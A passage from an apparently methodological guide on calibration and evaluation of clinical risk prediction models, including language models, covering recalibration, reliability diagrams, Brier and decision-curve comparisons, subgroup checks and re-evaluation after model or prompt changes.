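Using the test patients to choose between corrections causes the same problem. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), whose models predict antibiotic resistance and are not language models, fitted two kinds of correction on validation data, but used the ECE on the test set to decide which to keep and then reported that same ECE. The median ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.014. Selection cannot explain most of an improvement this large, but it probably made the final figure a little too low.

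Riley and colleagues' guidance doesn't cover the sample size for recalibration. Ebrahim planned simulations with local samples of 100 or 500 patients and counted a correction as failed if every patient in the sample had the same outcome. At an event rate of 3%, about 1 in 20 samples of 100 patients contains no events. With few events, correcting the intercept alone is safer than fitting a flexible curve, because it estimates only one number.

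5. Give a reliability diagram, the calibration intercept and slope, and a bias-corrected summary, all with confidence intervals. The diagram shows which patients have wrong risks. The intercept and slope are optional in the STRATOS guidance, but they take one line to report, and reviewers need them to pool studies. The summary is for comparing models.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues' Global Inversion method suits the last purpose because it needs only the calibration curve and its standard error at each point, and they provide R code. In their simulations, it was the only one of four corrections that removed much of the bias from E90, the 90th percentile of the errors. The last part of this step is a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event, which for a language model also shows whether the answers cluster on a few round numbers.

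6. Compare the model with the null model on the Brier score, and with treating everyone and treating no one on a decision curve. Without these comparisons, a bad score can look good. The raw risks of the intensive-care model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* had a Brier score of 0.174 on outside patients, when a constant prediction would have scored 0.105.

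*Cite What You Explore* (2026), a language-model study, comes close to this standard. The researchers recalibrated three models on a validation set, found that the raw Brier scores were worse than that of a constant prediction, and reported ICI and net benefit per 1,000 observations. But their thresholds were below, near and above the average prevalence of eight diseases, so they may not match the ones doctors would use.

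Experts disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues report them for ADNEX but exempt measures of clinical utility from their advice to report intervals, noting that intervals for these measures contradict the principles of decision analysis. Hoessly recommends showing uncertainty because the observed net benefit varies from sample to sample. Showing an interval does no harm as long as nobody treats one that includes 0 as proof that the model is useless.

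7. Check important subgroups and at least one other hospital. An accurate average can hide errors in opposite directions for different patients, and event rates and records differ between hospitals. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend looking at how performance varies as well as at its average. Compare subgroups with a corrected summary or with diagrams that show intervals, since a small group's ECE or ICI will usually be higher by chance.

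The study should report how the original correction performs at the second hospital before fitting a new one. Adjusting for the local event rate first may help. In the antibiotic-resistance study, this adjustment lowered ECE in 4 of the 5 cases where a hospital's rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, from an average of 0.061 to 0.037. The remaining error shows that the new event rate was only part of the difference.

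8. Repeat the measurements whenever the model, the prompt or the hospital's record system changes. A correction fitted to one version's outputs may be wrong for the next. The first check needs no new outcomes. Run the stored test patients through the new version with the same prompt and compare the risks, the diagram and the decision curve with the old ones. A second check on recent patients is necessary even if nothing in the model has changed, because patients and record-keeping also change. The O:E ratio is the quickest measure to update, but with 100 new events it can reliably detect only errors of more than about 20%.
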